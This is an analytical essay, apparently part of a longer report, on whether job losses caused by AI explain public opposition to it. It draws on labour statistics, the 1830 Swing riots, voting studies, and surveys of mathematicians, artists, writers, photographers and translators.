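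Estimates of job losses across all white-collar work depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people never being hired, and says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

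Levanon, the institute's chief economist, put the shortfall at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using growth between 2015 and 2019 as the baseline. The two estimates seem to cover somewhat different sets of jobs, but the figure can double when researchers change the baseline and the definition, so it is a poor measure of how many people AI has harmed.

Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share in the broader economy had hardly changed.

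Young people's fears match the labour market better than the overall figures suggest. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI among under-30s rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and young workers are the ones whose employment has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned after 2023, and experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs.

Even so, missing jobs alone can't account for the 16-point change among the young. If exposed occupations would normally employ half of all workers aged 22 to 25, a 19% gap would mean missing jobs for fewer than 10% of them. Even if everyone affected turned against AI as a result, the change would be well short of 16 points. Fear could account for more, since one graduate's failed job search can make classmates worry about their own prospects.

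### How many people say AI has cost them a job?

Pollsters have rarely asked people directly whether they have lost a job to AI, and polls that compare those people's opinion of AI with everyone else's are even harder to find. The best recent figure comes from Dixon's YouGov survey of 1,250 employed adults in July and August 2026. In that survey, 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and another 3% to 4% weren't sure. About 6% said they had found a job that hadn't existed before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement related to AI.

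The survey left out everyone who was unemployed at the time, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. It also relied on people who had chosen to join YouGov's panel. 3% of 1,250 is about 38 people. Dixon doesn't report what they think of AI, and the margin of error for a group that small would be about 16 points in either direction.

In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were unemployed after a layoff to explain in their own words why they had lost their job. Only 1% gave AI or automation as the main reason. Bloomberg reports that the survey included about 660 unemployed people, so 1% is around seven of them. The most common answers were restructuring (15%) and cost-cutting (11%), according to HRD.

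Employers mention AI much more often. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* reports that AI was the top reason companies cited for job cuts. Hartley and colleagues list seven big firms that have blamed AI for major job cuts since 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Some of these companies may be doing the "AI washing" that Frank and colleagues describe. Companies that give public reasons for cuts also account for only some job losses, so AI could be the top reason in announcements but a minor one among all laid-off workers.

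But workers don't always know why they lost a job. According to HR Dive, Gallup's researchers note that "restructuring" may reflect decisions about AI that managers never explained to staff. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, lost a job writing advocacy letters to government officials and suspects that AI had something to do with it. The Star describes her case in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults. Schalhoub could reasonably answer either "yes" or "not sure" to Dixon's question.

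Asking people about their acquaintances as well produces much higher numbers. In a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of young Americans said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. This is consistent with Dixon's 3%, because many people can know the same person who lost a job.

### How much opposition could lost jobs explain?

The earlier worked example calculated harm's contribution to opposition by multiplying the share of people harmed, an invented 10%, by the average effect on each. Dixon's figure can replace that 10%. Nobody has measured how much losing a job to AI affects opposition, so the table keeps the invented effect of 40 points and also shows the most that job loss could contribute. The total opposition to explain is the 52% of adults who told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

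| Who counts as having lost a job to AI | Share | Contribution if the effect is 40 points | Highest possible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who said yes | 3% | 1.2 points | 3 points |
| Those who said yes or weren't sure | 7% | 2.8 points | 7 points |
| The same, plus every unemployed person | 11% | 4.3 points | 11 points |

The last row is deliberately extreme. It assumes that AI put every unemployed person out of work, although Gallup's survey suggests that very few of them would say it did. Dixon gives the official unemployment rate at the time as 4.1%, so even under this assumption, lost jobs would account for about 4 of the 52 points. In the first row, which is more realistic, they explain almost none of the opposition.

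The table leaves out people who kept their job but lost hours, clients or pay, and people who weren't hired. Adding the white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million jobs wouldn't change the result much. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and each job would have gone to a different person, those people would make up about 0.6% of American adults. Some groups, most obviously artists and writers, have suffered much heavier losses, but they are a small part of the public.

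Career gains from AI may also reduce opposition to it. Three times as many workers credited AI with a promotion or advancement as blamed it for a lost job. If a promotion made people 40 percentage points less likely to oppose AI, promotions would lower total opposition by 3.6 points, three times what lost jobs would add. Being fired probably affects people more than being promoted, so the two effects may be closer in size. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that AI's effects on jobs so far have produced much opposition.

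Fear of job loss could drive more opposition to AI than job loss itself. In all, 27% of workers worry about technology making their job obsolete. If that worry made them 20 points more likely to oppose AI, it would raise opposition among all workers by about 5 points. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. The same effect among them would raise opposition among all Americans by 10 points.

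Hartley and colleagues didn't ask whether fear has any such effect. Workers who use AI are more afraid of losing their job to it than those who don't. Yet frequent users in the Annenberg survey were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country. A programmer may expect AI both to benefit the country and to take her job because she is impressed by what it can do.

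## Do workers in exposed jobs oppose AI more, or vote differently?

New technology has sometimes provoked the most resistance where it harmed workers the most. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers and village craftsmen in England took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Many rioters targeted threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, and attacked 514 of them in the second half of 1830 alone.

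Before the machines arrived, threshing by hand with a flail supplied up to half of labourers' winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, so farmers needed fewer workers. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 60 regional newspapers and surveys organised by the Board of Agriculture for threshing machines, then compared their locations with records of the riots across 9,674 parishes. At least one riot broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine, compared with 13.6% of parishes without one.

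### How soil type separated cause from correlation

The difference between those two figures may understate or overstate the effect of the machines. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them, which would make the effect look too small. Or parishes with many poor labourers may have been more likely both to get machines and to riot, which would make it look too big.

Ideally, chance would have decided which parishes got machines, and the soil did something close to that. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. A parish on heavy clay therefore had less reason to acquire a machine, whatever its labourers were like. Economists call an outside influence of this kind an instrument. Caprettini and Voth used it in three steps, after accounting for differences such as population density and distance from the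 first riot:

1. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines, on average, than parishes with no heavy soil.
2. They also had 0.218 fewer riots.
3. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each extra machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034, or about 6.4, extra riots.

The third step assumes that heavy soil affected unrest only through machines, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Parishes with more heavy soil resembled other parishes in population density, mix of occupations and spending on poor relief, and they had been no more or less prone to unrest in the decades before 1830. But the 1830 harvest was poor, which could have hurt wheat-growing parishes more for reasons unrelated to machines.

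The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is almost certainly too high, because most of the machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had published advertisements mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

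Even here, the recorded machines account for only a small part of the unrest. About 5% of parishes had a machine on record, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. Many must have had unrecorded machines. Others may have followed their neighbours' example, since there was more unrest in parishes closer to the first riot.

The machines' effect also seems to have depended on whether labourers had other ways to support themselves. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where people could leave for other work, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on such small groups of parishes.

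Language models are less likely to provoke the kind of reaction that threshing machines did, for two reasons. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, while AI has so far displaced far fewer people. Lost work is also harder to trace to AI. A translator whose agency sends her less work can't tell whether AI is the reason, whereas a labourer could see the machine that had replaced him standing in a local barn.

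### Are people in exposed jobs more opposed to AI?

Support for regulating AI did not differ significantly by occupation in a survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.3, and support rose with age, education and income. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concerns about job losses are widely shared rather than concentrated in particular groups.

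The survey's measure of occupation was too crude to establish this. It had only four categories: professionals and managers, skilled non-manual workers, manual workers, and people outside the labour force. A surgeon and a translator would both count as professionals, though AI threatens their work to very different degrees. If AI threatened one professional in five and raised those people's support for regulation by 0.5 points, the average for all professionals would rise by just 0.1 points, which this survey could easily miss. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers make small differences even harder to detect.

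The survey gives better evidence on whether having a job matters at all. People outside the labour force have no job for AI to take, yet they supported regulation about as much as workers of similar age, education and income. This is some evidence against the idea that workers want regulation mainly to protect their own jobs. But support for regulation is an imprecise measure of opposition to AI, since many Americans want more regulation without expecting AI to harm the country on balance.

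Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Some proposals aimed to protect people's safety and others to promote innovation. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was safety.

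People who expected AI to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety, and this held for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. So personal expectations were related to choices about regulation, even though broad occupation was not related to support for it.

It is less clear that people's expectations led to their choices. Few people can know how military AI will affect them, so many probably based their answer to that question on their general feeling about AI. Someone who already distrusts the technology will tend to predict that it will harm them and also to choose the safer proposal. The experiment randomised the proposals but not people's expectations, so it can't rule this out.

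One comparison points against the self-interest explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg identified 1,632 people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job. Such people tend to have office jobs with high exposure scores, yet their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these advantages. Money and education may explain the difference, since a well-paid manager can more easily recover from losing a job, but the result doesn't support the idea that exposure alone makes people more cautious about AI.

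### Why a job title is a poor guide to expected losses

*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* shows that workers' expectations about AI only loosely match experts' scores of how exposed their occupations are. The two were correlated, but expectations also varied with education, gender, age and sector. In this representative British survey, 24% of workers expected to lose out from AI in their work, 10% expected to gain, and about two-thirds expected neither.

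This weakens any test that relies on occupation. Suppose exposure scores have a correlation of 0.3 with expecting to lose out, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and expecting to lose out has the same correlation with opposing AI. If exposure affects opinion only through this expectation, its correlation with opposition will be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A study could easily miss a correlation that small, even if fear of personal loss was turning people against AI.

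The same British survey compared the policies that expected winners and losers wanted. The two groups supported income redistribution to a similar degree, although economic self-interest would lead expected losers to want more of it, because they are more likely to need it. The groups differed over investment in education and training, and over immigration. Immigration policy does not directly affect whether an employer replaces someone with AI, so expectations about AI may be linked to broader political outlooks.

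Earlier research is also mixed on how much personal fear matters. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* and concluded that people's perceived risk of being replaced explains little of their attitude toward AI. This seems to conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about people who expect AI to affect them badly, possibly because Lundgren and Tallberg asked about any personal effect of AI, while the risk of being replaced concerns only jobs.

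### Robots, AI and the radical right

Technology can change how people vote without turning them against the technology. According to Antoniades and colleagues, research has found that the adoption of industrial robots increased support for the far right and for economic nationalism. But workers have continued to blame their insecurity on trade and immigration rather than on automation. In the 2020 US presidential campaign, Andrew Yang, a Democratic candidate, made job losses from technology his central theme, but it did not gain broad support among voters.

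This differs from 1830, when labourers attacked the machines themselves. It also makes votes a poor measure of opposition to AI. A factory worker who loses a job to a robot may vote for an anti-immigration party without objecting to robots. The harm would then have a large political effect that a survey about technology would not detect.

Studies of AI and voting disagree about the direction of the effect. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* used European Social Survey data on workers in 26 countries. It scored each occupation by how much its tasks overlapped with the capabilities described in AI patents. Workers in more exposed occupations supported radical-right parties more. The statistical analysis suggested that this was because these workers wrongly blamed migration for their difficulties and had lost trust in politics.

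*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found almost the reverse in Western Europe. Workers in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, and so see less need for redistribution or for populist parties that increasingly favour welfare spending.

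Antoniades and colleagues found that AI helped the Democrats in the United States. They measured each county's exposure using the number of job vacancies per unemployed person and the share of this due to AI jobs, then compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, equivalent to about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points.

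Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that AI hiring improved the local economy, and moderate voters rewarded the party of the sitting president, Joe Biden. The second is that AI jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. If the first reason is right, the same boom under a Republican president would have won votes for the Republicans. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in vacancies. Although the researchers accounted for robots, import competition and Covid-19, the counties that gained AI jobs may still have been thriving for other reasons.

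### How three measures of exposure can give three answers

The three results may not conflict as much as they seem to, because the studies count different people as exposed. Consider three invented workers:

- A factory inspector checks parts for defects. Companies have patented AI systems that do this, so she scores highly on a measure based on patents, but a chatbot can do little of her job.
- A copywriter scores highly on a measure of what language models can do, such as the one by Eloundou and colleagues, but may score low on the patent measure.
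- A hotel receptionist lives in a county full of AI start-ups. She counts as exposed on the measure based on vacancies, whatever AI can do in her own job.

The inspector may fear for her job and drift towards the radical right. The copywriter may take on more clients, earn more and want lower taxes. The receptionist may be pleased that her hotel is busy and vote for the president's party. Studying each of them would produce a different finding about how "AI exposure" affects voting, and all three findings could be correct.

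The 26-country study used European Social Survey waves from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the workers surveyed can't have been reacting to chatbots. The patent score may have identified people whose jobs were already vulnerable to older kinds of automation, in which case the study partly repeats the finding about robots. The US study, by contrast, covers the early boom after ChatGPT's release, when companies were hiring people with AI skills.

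None of these three results shows whether exposed workers oppose AI. The European workers who turned to the radical right seem to have blamed migration, and the American moderates who voted Democratic seem to have liked their local economy.

### When an apparent effect is really education

Education can also create or hide a link between exposure and politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis 2026) shows how this works for AI use. In Gallup's panel of American workers at the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap had grown from 3.6 points in the spring of 2024 to 5.3. This gap alone doesn't show that Democrats are more open to AI, because differences in education could help explain it.

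But 57% of the Democrats in the sample had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates are about twice as likely as other workers to use AI in their jobs. Suppose that 36% of graduates and 18% of non-graduates use AI frequently, whichever party they support. The totals would be:

- Democrats: (0.57 × 36%) + (0.43 × 18%) = 28.3%
- Republicans: (0.30 × 36%) + (0.70 × 18%) = 23.4%

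These invented rates produce a gap of nearly five points, close to the real one, even though party has no effect on AI use in this example. Bloom and Makridis found a similar pattern in their data: the party gap became small once they accounted for education. When they also compared people in similar occupations and industries, the gap disappeared, and in some versions of the analysis it reversed.

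Democrats were also about as likely as Republicans to think technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years (14.1% compared with 13.1%). These figures leave out people who only ever described themselves as independents, so they don't cover the whole workforce.

The same problem affects studies of voting. Graduates are more likely to work in jobs exposed to language models, and they are generally less likely to vote for the radical right. If a study doesn't fully account for education, exposure to language models may appear to reduce support for the radical right when the effect comes from education.

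Controlling for too many variables can be just as misleading. Occupational exposure is a property of the job, so comparing only people in the same occupation removes the difference being studied. Researchers would learn the most by comparing people with similar education and incomes whose jobs AI threatens to different degrees, and asking them directly what they think of AI.

### What happened when AI reached mathematics

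Mathematicians had an unusually sudden change in exposure to AI in 2026. In May an AI model solved a well-known geometry problem, and in August researchers learned of ten more advances by AI in mathematics and computer science. In September an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations of fluid flow, was announced as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were preparing a survey. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) reports the responses of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions.

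In the survey, 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the survey's charts that 9% had become more likely to stay, 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job (one that can lead to a permanent post), and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

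The survey asked about attitudes to AI as well as career prospects. Among those who said whether they enjoyed using AI for research, 55% disliked it and 31% liked it. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.5% would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Brandenberger and colleagues also asked for respondents' general opinion of AI in mathematics, but not of AI as a whole, and a mathematician could dislike AI's effect on mathematics while welcoming its use in medicine.

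These figures suggest that sudden exposure and negative attitudes can occur together, but they don't show that one caused the other. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and deliberately offered very little analysis. They did not compare the opinions of people whose prospects had worsened with everyone else's, and they had no earlier survey of the same people and no matching group of young historians or chemists. The form spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in.

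The results could be too mild because almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

Most of the career losses were only expected, but some respondents had already been harmed. One said that another group had used AI to publish a result first. Others had become afraid to discuss unfinished work in case someone gave the problem to an AI model. A researcher could in principle verify these harms. Lower motivation is weaker evidence of harm, because feeling discouraged by AI is partly an opinion about it.

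Respondents had wider concerns despite these high personal stakes. Those with different opinions of AI agreed most in worrying about its implications beyond mathematics, the strain on people who review papers, and unequal access to computing power. One respondent felt pressure to use AI to keep up but wanted to avoid it because of its effects on the environment, society, and mathematics. Another thought it was parochial to worry about mathematics when humanity's survival was at stake.

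People's reactions also depended on what they had valued about their work. One respondent found AI helpful day to day but had grown "much more pessimistic about the future", expecting it to overtake them soon. Another was fairly relaxed because they had always cared more about learning the answer than about finding it themselves.

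## Do artists and writers oppose AI because it has cost them work?

Artists and writers have better grounds than most people for blaming AI for lost income, because image generators and chatbots produce cheap substitutes for what they sell. Many also detest it. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, and found that 99% disliked generative AI, including 92% who disliked it strongly, and that 85% never used it in their work.

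In the same survey, far fewer artists (54%) said AI had reduced their income, and 43% gave a neutral answer. At least 45% of the artists must therefore have disliked AI without reporting a loss of income. But 90% said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, so the share who disliked it without reporting fewer opportunities could be as low as 9%. Lost opportunities are harder to verify than lost income, though, and artists who already dislike AI may be quicker to blame it when they get fewer enquiries.

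The survey can't show whether losing income makes artists dislike AI more, because almost everyone in it disliked AI. Only about four of the 378 people (1%) didn't. Even if all four were artists who had lost no income, 100% of those who had lost income would dislike AI, compared with about 98% of the rest.

### Who answered the survey

The near-unanimity may be largely due to who took part. The first author, a professional illustrator, asked artists in their social network to share a sign-up form on sites such as Bluesky, Tumblr and Discord. Online communities supplied 343 of the 378 respondents, and a convention and personal contacts supplied the rest. The researchers presented the survey as being about AI's effects on the workplace, and acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong, negative views.

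Artists recruited online also had to show evidence, such as a portfolio, that they were professionals. This kept out impostors, but it may have deterred artists who use AI discreetly. One respondent wrote that for an illustrator in any serious field, getting caught with AI art is "a death sentence".

About two-thirds of the artists identified as LGBTQ+. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, invited people with both positive and negative attitudes toward AI, but it had trouble recruiting supporters and most volunteers were critics. The study notes that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans tend to view AI much more negatively than other Americans.

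Artists recruited in other ways are much more divided. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) analyses a survey of about 250 artists in which 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46% called AI art models a positive development for art and 27% disagreed.

### Opponents who haven't lost income

Three other surveys also found that opposition to AI was more common than losses from it. Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK in early 2025. According to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future.

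The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creators, most of them illustrators and manga artists. About 12% had lost earnings because of AI, but 89% considered it a serious threat to their livelihood, as Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"*.

The Association of Photographers, a British professional body, surveyed its members in January 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that 58% of those who replied had lost commissioned work to AI, and that 90% weren't interested in licensing their pictures for AI training.

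| Creators | Reported a loss | Opposition | Opponents without a loss, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artists | 54% (income) | 99% dislike generative AI | 45% |
| UK novelists | 39% (income) | 97% extremely negative about AI writing whole novels | 58% |
| UK photographers | 58% (commissions) | 90% wouldn't license work for training | 32% |
| Japanese creators | 12% (income) | 88% want training banned or subject to prior permission | 76% |

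The last column assumes that the same people answered both questions and that everyone who reported a loss is also an opponent. Out of every 100 novelists, 61 didn't report a loss, and at least 58 of those 61 were extremely negative about AI writing novels. That is at least 95% of the novelists who didn't report a loss, compared with 97% of all novelists, so lost income can have added no more than about two points to the total.

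Fear of future income losses may also have added to the novelists' opposition to AI. But 15% of them didn't expect AI to reduce their income, and at least four in five of that group were also extremely negative about AI.

Artists and writers may also oppose AI because of other people's losses. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, and Collett says most novelists depend on other work, such as copywriting and translation, that AI is rapidly taking away. Even a novelist whose income has held up probably knows someone who has lost income.

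The 97% figure may also make the novelists' opposition look broader than it was. Four in five of all Collett's respondents, including agents and publishing staff, agreed that AI benefits parts of society.

### How large are the losses?

The most dramatic figure for creators' losses is probably the £34,900 that the average British photographer is supposed to have lost to AI. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that this was up 142% from £14,400 the year before. About 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied to the survey.

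The published total doesn't fit the average of £34,900. PetaPixel gives the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar amount shows that the writer meant £1.012 million. A total of £1,012 million would imply about 29,000 photographers, nearly ten times the association's membership. At £34,900 each, £1.012 million covers only 29 people, yet about 348 of the 600 respondents (58%) had lost work. Either only one in twelve of them gave an amount, or one of the published figures is wrong.

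Isabelle Doran, the association's chief executive, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that photographers had lost about £43 million, or £14,400 each (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). That total is £14,400 multiplied by all 3,000 members, although 42% of respondents had lost no commissions. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) gives a loss of £104.7 million for 2026, calculated the same way from the new average. If only 29 people gave amounts, a few large losses could account for most of the apparent increase.

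The 65% drop that the association reported in the number of pictures photographers licensed also overstates the decline. The average per person fell 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. PhotoWorkout's totals of about 1.8 million and 628,000 pictures suggest that roughly 171 people answered this question in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the 65% drop comes from fewer people answering.

The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release for a campaign to change government policy, states that members' income "is down by 142%". Income from photography can't fall by more than 100%, and respondents' income had risen by 10% over the year. The figure of 58% who lost commissions is more credible, and it was the same in both years. But it counts anyone who lost a commission, even a photographer who replaced it with a better one.

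Writers' reports of losses vary just as widely. Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, told the same committee that 86% of authors in its surveys said AI had already reduced their ability to earn. Among the novelists Cambridge surveyed, 39% said it had reduced their income. The surveys asked different questions and covered different mixes of writers, and a campaigning union's survey may over-represent members who have lost work.

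Records from online freelancing platforms measure lost work independently of what freelancers think of AI. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the AI releases of 2022. Top earners had the steepest declines, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites another study that found larger effects on demand. In the eight months after ChatGPT came out, job posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work. Posts for image work fell 17% after image generators became available to clients.

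A 5% average fall can hide severe losses for a few people. In the Japanese survey, 9.3% of creators lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. If those two groups typically lost 30% and 75%, and nobody else's income changed, the average loss would be

(0.093 × 30%) + (0.027 × 75%) = 4.8%.

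This is almost the same as the measured fall on the freelancing platform, even though 88% of creators in the example lost nothing.

Wider pay data don't show a collapse either. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, from the Association for Cultural Economics International, reports that Makridis compared artistic occupations more and less exposed to language models and found no clear short-run fall in earnings. The effect on employment was ambiguous. He used exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues designed for language models, so his results are more informative about copywriters than about illustrators, who compete mainly with image generators.

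### Do artists withdraw where AI competes with them?

On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, illustrators posted less after AI began competing with them. In October 2022, the US company Anlatan launched an image generator for this style of art through its subscription service, NovelAI. By November, about 22% of new illustration posts were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because comics were harder to generate with characters that look the same from panel to panel.

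In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out the fewer than 0.5% of established creators who had taken up AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and by 14.3% among creators who linked to commercial sites. The fall was larger among illustrators who drew characters and series for which AI users had produced large numbers of images. Illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks. Kim, Jin and Lee conclude that actual competition from AI played a significant part in the decline, alongside any fear of AI.

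This is good evidence that losing an audience changes what artists do, but weaker evidence about what they think of AI, since an illustrator may post less because posting no longer pays. The method also removes any reaction that illustrators and comic artists shared. If both groups had cut their uploads by 5% in protest at AI companies training on their work, the 10.1% would not include that drop.

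### Translators lost more work but used AI more

In a 2024 Society of Authors survey of 787 members, translators were more likely than illustrators to have lost work to AI, but also more likely to have used it. Among translators, 36% had lost work to AI and 43% said it had reduced their earnings, compared with 26% and 37% of illustrators, according to Publishers Weekly. Yet 37% of translators had used AI in their work, the highest share of any group, while only about one in ten illustrators had, the lowest share, The Bookseller reports. If losing work to AI made creators avoid it, we would expect translators to use it less than illustrators do.

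One possible reason translators both lose work to AI and use it is that software can produce a passable draft translation. A translator can save time with the draft, but her client can also decide to pay her less or do without her. Ganley told the Lords committee that publishers now ask translators to correct machine translations for lower fees. Only 8% of translators in the 2024 survey said they had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to, but lower fees can push translators to use AI without such a request.

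*Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes an "adoption bind" in which these freelancers use the same AI tools that their clients can use instead of hiring them. How often creators use AI is therefore a poor measure of whether they approve of it.

In the 2024 survey, almost three-quarters of translators and a similar share of illustrators were worried about their future income, although translators had lost more work. If lost work alone explained the worry, translators would have been more worried. The survey therefore doesn't show a difference in how much the two groups disliked AI, but each group was only part of a sample of 787, so it could have missed a modest one.

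Artists can also come to use AI more and object to it more at the same time. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, starting with 17 and finishing with 13. The painters first resisted AI, then used it pragmatically, often reluctantly and because their peers did, and later reconsidered its place in their work. They grew more concerned about copyright and insecure work as the tools spread.

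### Work used without permission

Lost income is only one of creators' grievances. They also object that AI companies trained models on their work without asking or paying, and many believe that AI damages the craft itself. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. An illustrator who replaces her lost income with a new client can still object to how a company got its training data. A licence fee may resolve that objection, but it won't help if she thinks machines shouldn't make art.

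Most writers seem willing to accept AI training on fair terms. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects payments for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members. Publishers Weekly reports that they weren't necessarily opposed to AI companies using their work if they gave permission (91%), were paid fairly (96%) and were credited (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence. The licensing society has an interest in that answer because collective licensing is its business, but the Society of Authors takes a similar position. Ganley told the Lords committee, "Authors are not against AI but they are against their work being stolen."

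Writers can hold this grievance without having lost work, or even knowing whether a company has used their writing. In the licensing society's survey, 77% didn't know whether AI companies had used their work. Among those who knew their work had been used, only 7% had given permission. Unpaid training could count as a realised harm, because the author has missed out on a fee. But payment alone wouldn't satisfy the many writers who also want to be asked for permission.

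Some creators reject AI training on almost any terms. In the Japanese survey, 62% wanted AI companies to get permission first, but 27% wanted training prohibited in principle, and a third rejected every proposed way of sharing revenue. In London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*, Doran says some British photographers might consider licensing their pictures if they got compensation and a real choice. She describes members asking why they should, when AI companies have already taken so many pictures without paying.

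Some photographers withdrew their work over AI training before image generators could have taken any of their commissions. In the summer of 2020, the stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 images for AI research and commercial use. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) found that the affected contributors left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professional and more successful photographers reacted most strongly.

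Given that timing, lost commissions are unlikely to explain the initial reaction. Self-interest could still have contributed, since professionals had the most valuable pictures to protect and may have foreseen competition.

Some artists report changing their minds in a similar way. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents experimented with early image generators but stopped after learning that the companies had used artists' work without permission.

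### Damage to the craft

Novelists object much more to some uses of AI than to others. In the Cambridge survey, 97% were extremely negative about using AI to write whole novels, 87% about using it to write short sections, 43% about using it to edit, and 30% about using it to find facts. A third of the novelists used AI, mainly for tasks they didn't consider creative.

Objections to how companies obtained training data can't explain these differences, because the same model can write a chapter or look up a date. Fear of competition explains some of them, since AI-written novels compete with human ones for readers. But a novelist who uses AI to edit her own draft doesn't create a rival, and many novelists still object strongly to that use. They see editing as part of the creative work. The novelist Stephen May worried that AI would remove the "friction" and "pain" that a first draft needs.

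Creators can have this objection even when the backlash against AI helps their business. An illustrator and printer in Jiang and colleagues' survey said AI art had brought in more customers who wanted handmade things, and others had built a clientele that values work made without AI. But the same demand also burdens artists, some of whom now record themselves working in case someone accuses them of using AI. This burden is a consequence of AI, though it comes from other people's suspicion of the technology rather than from competition with it.

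### Creators who like AI

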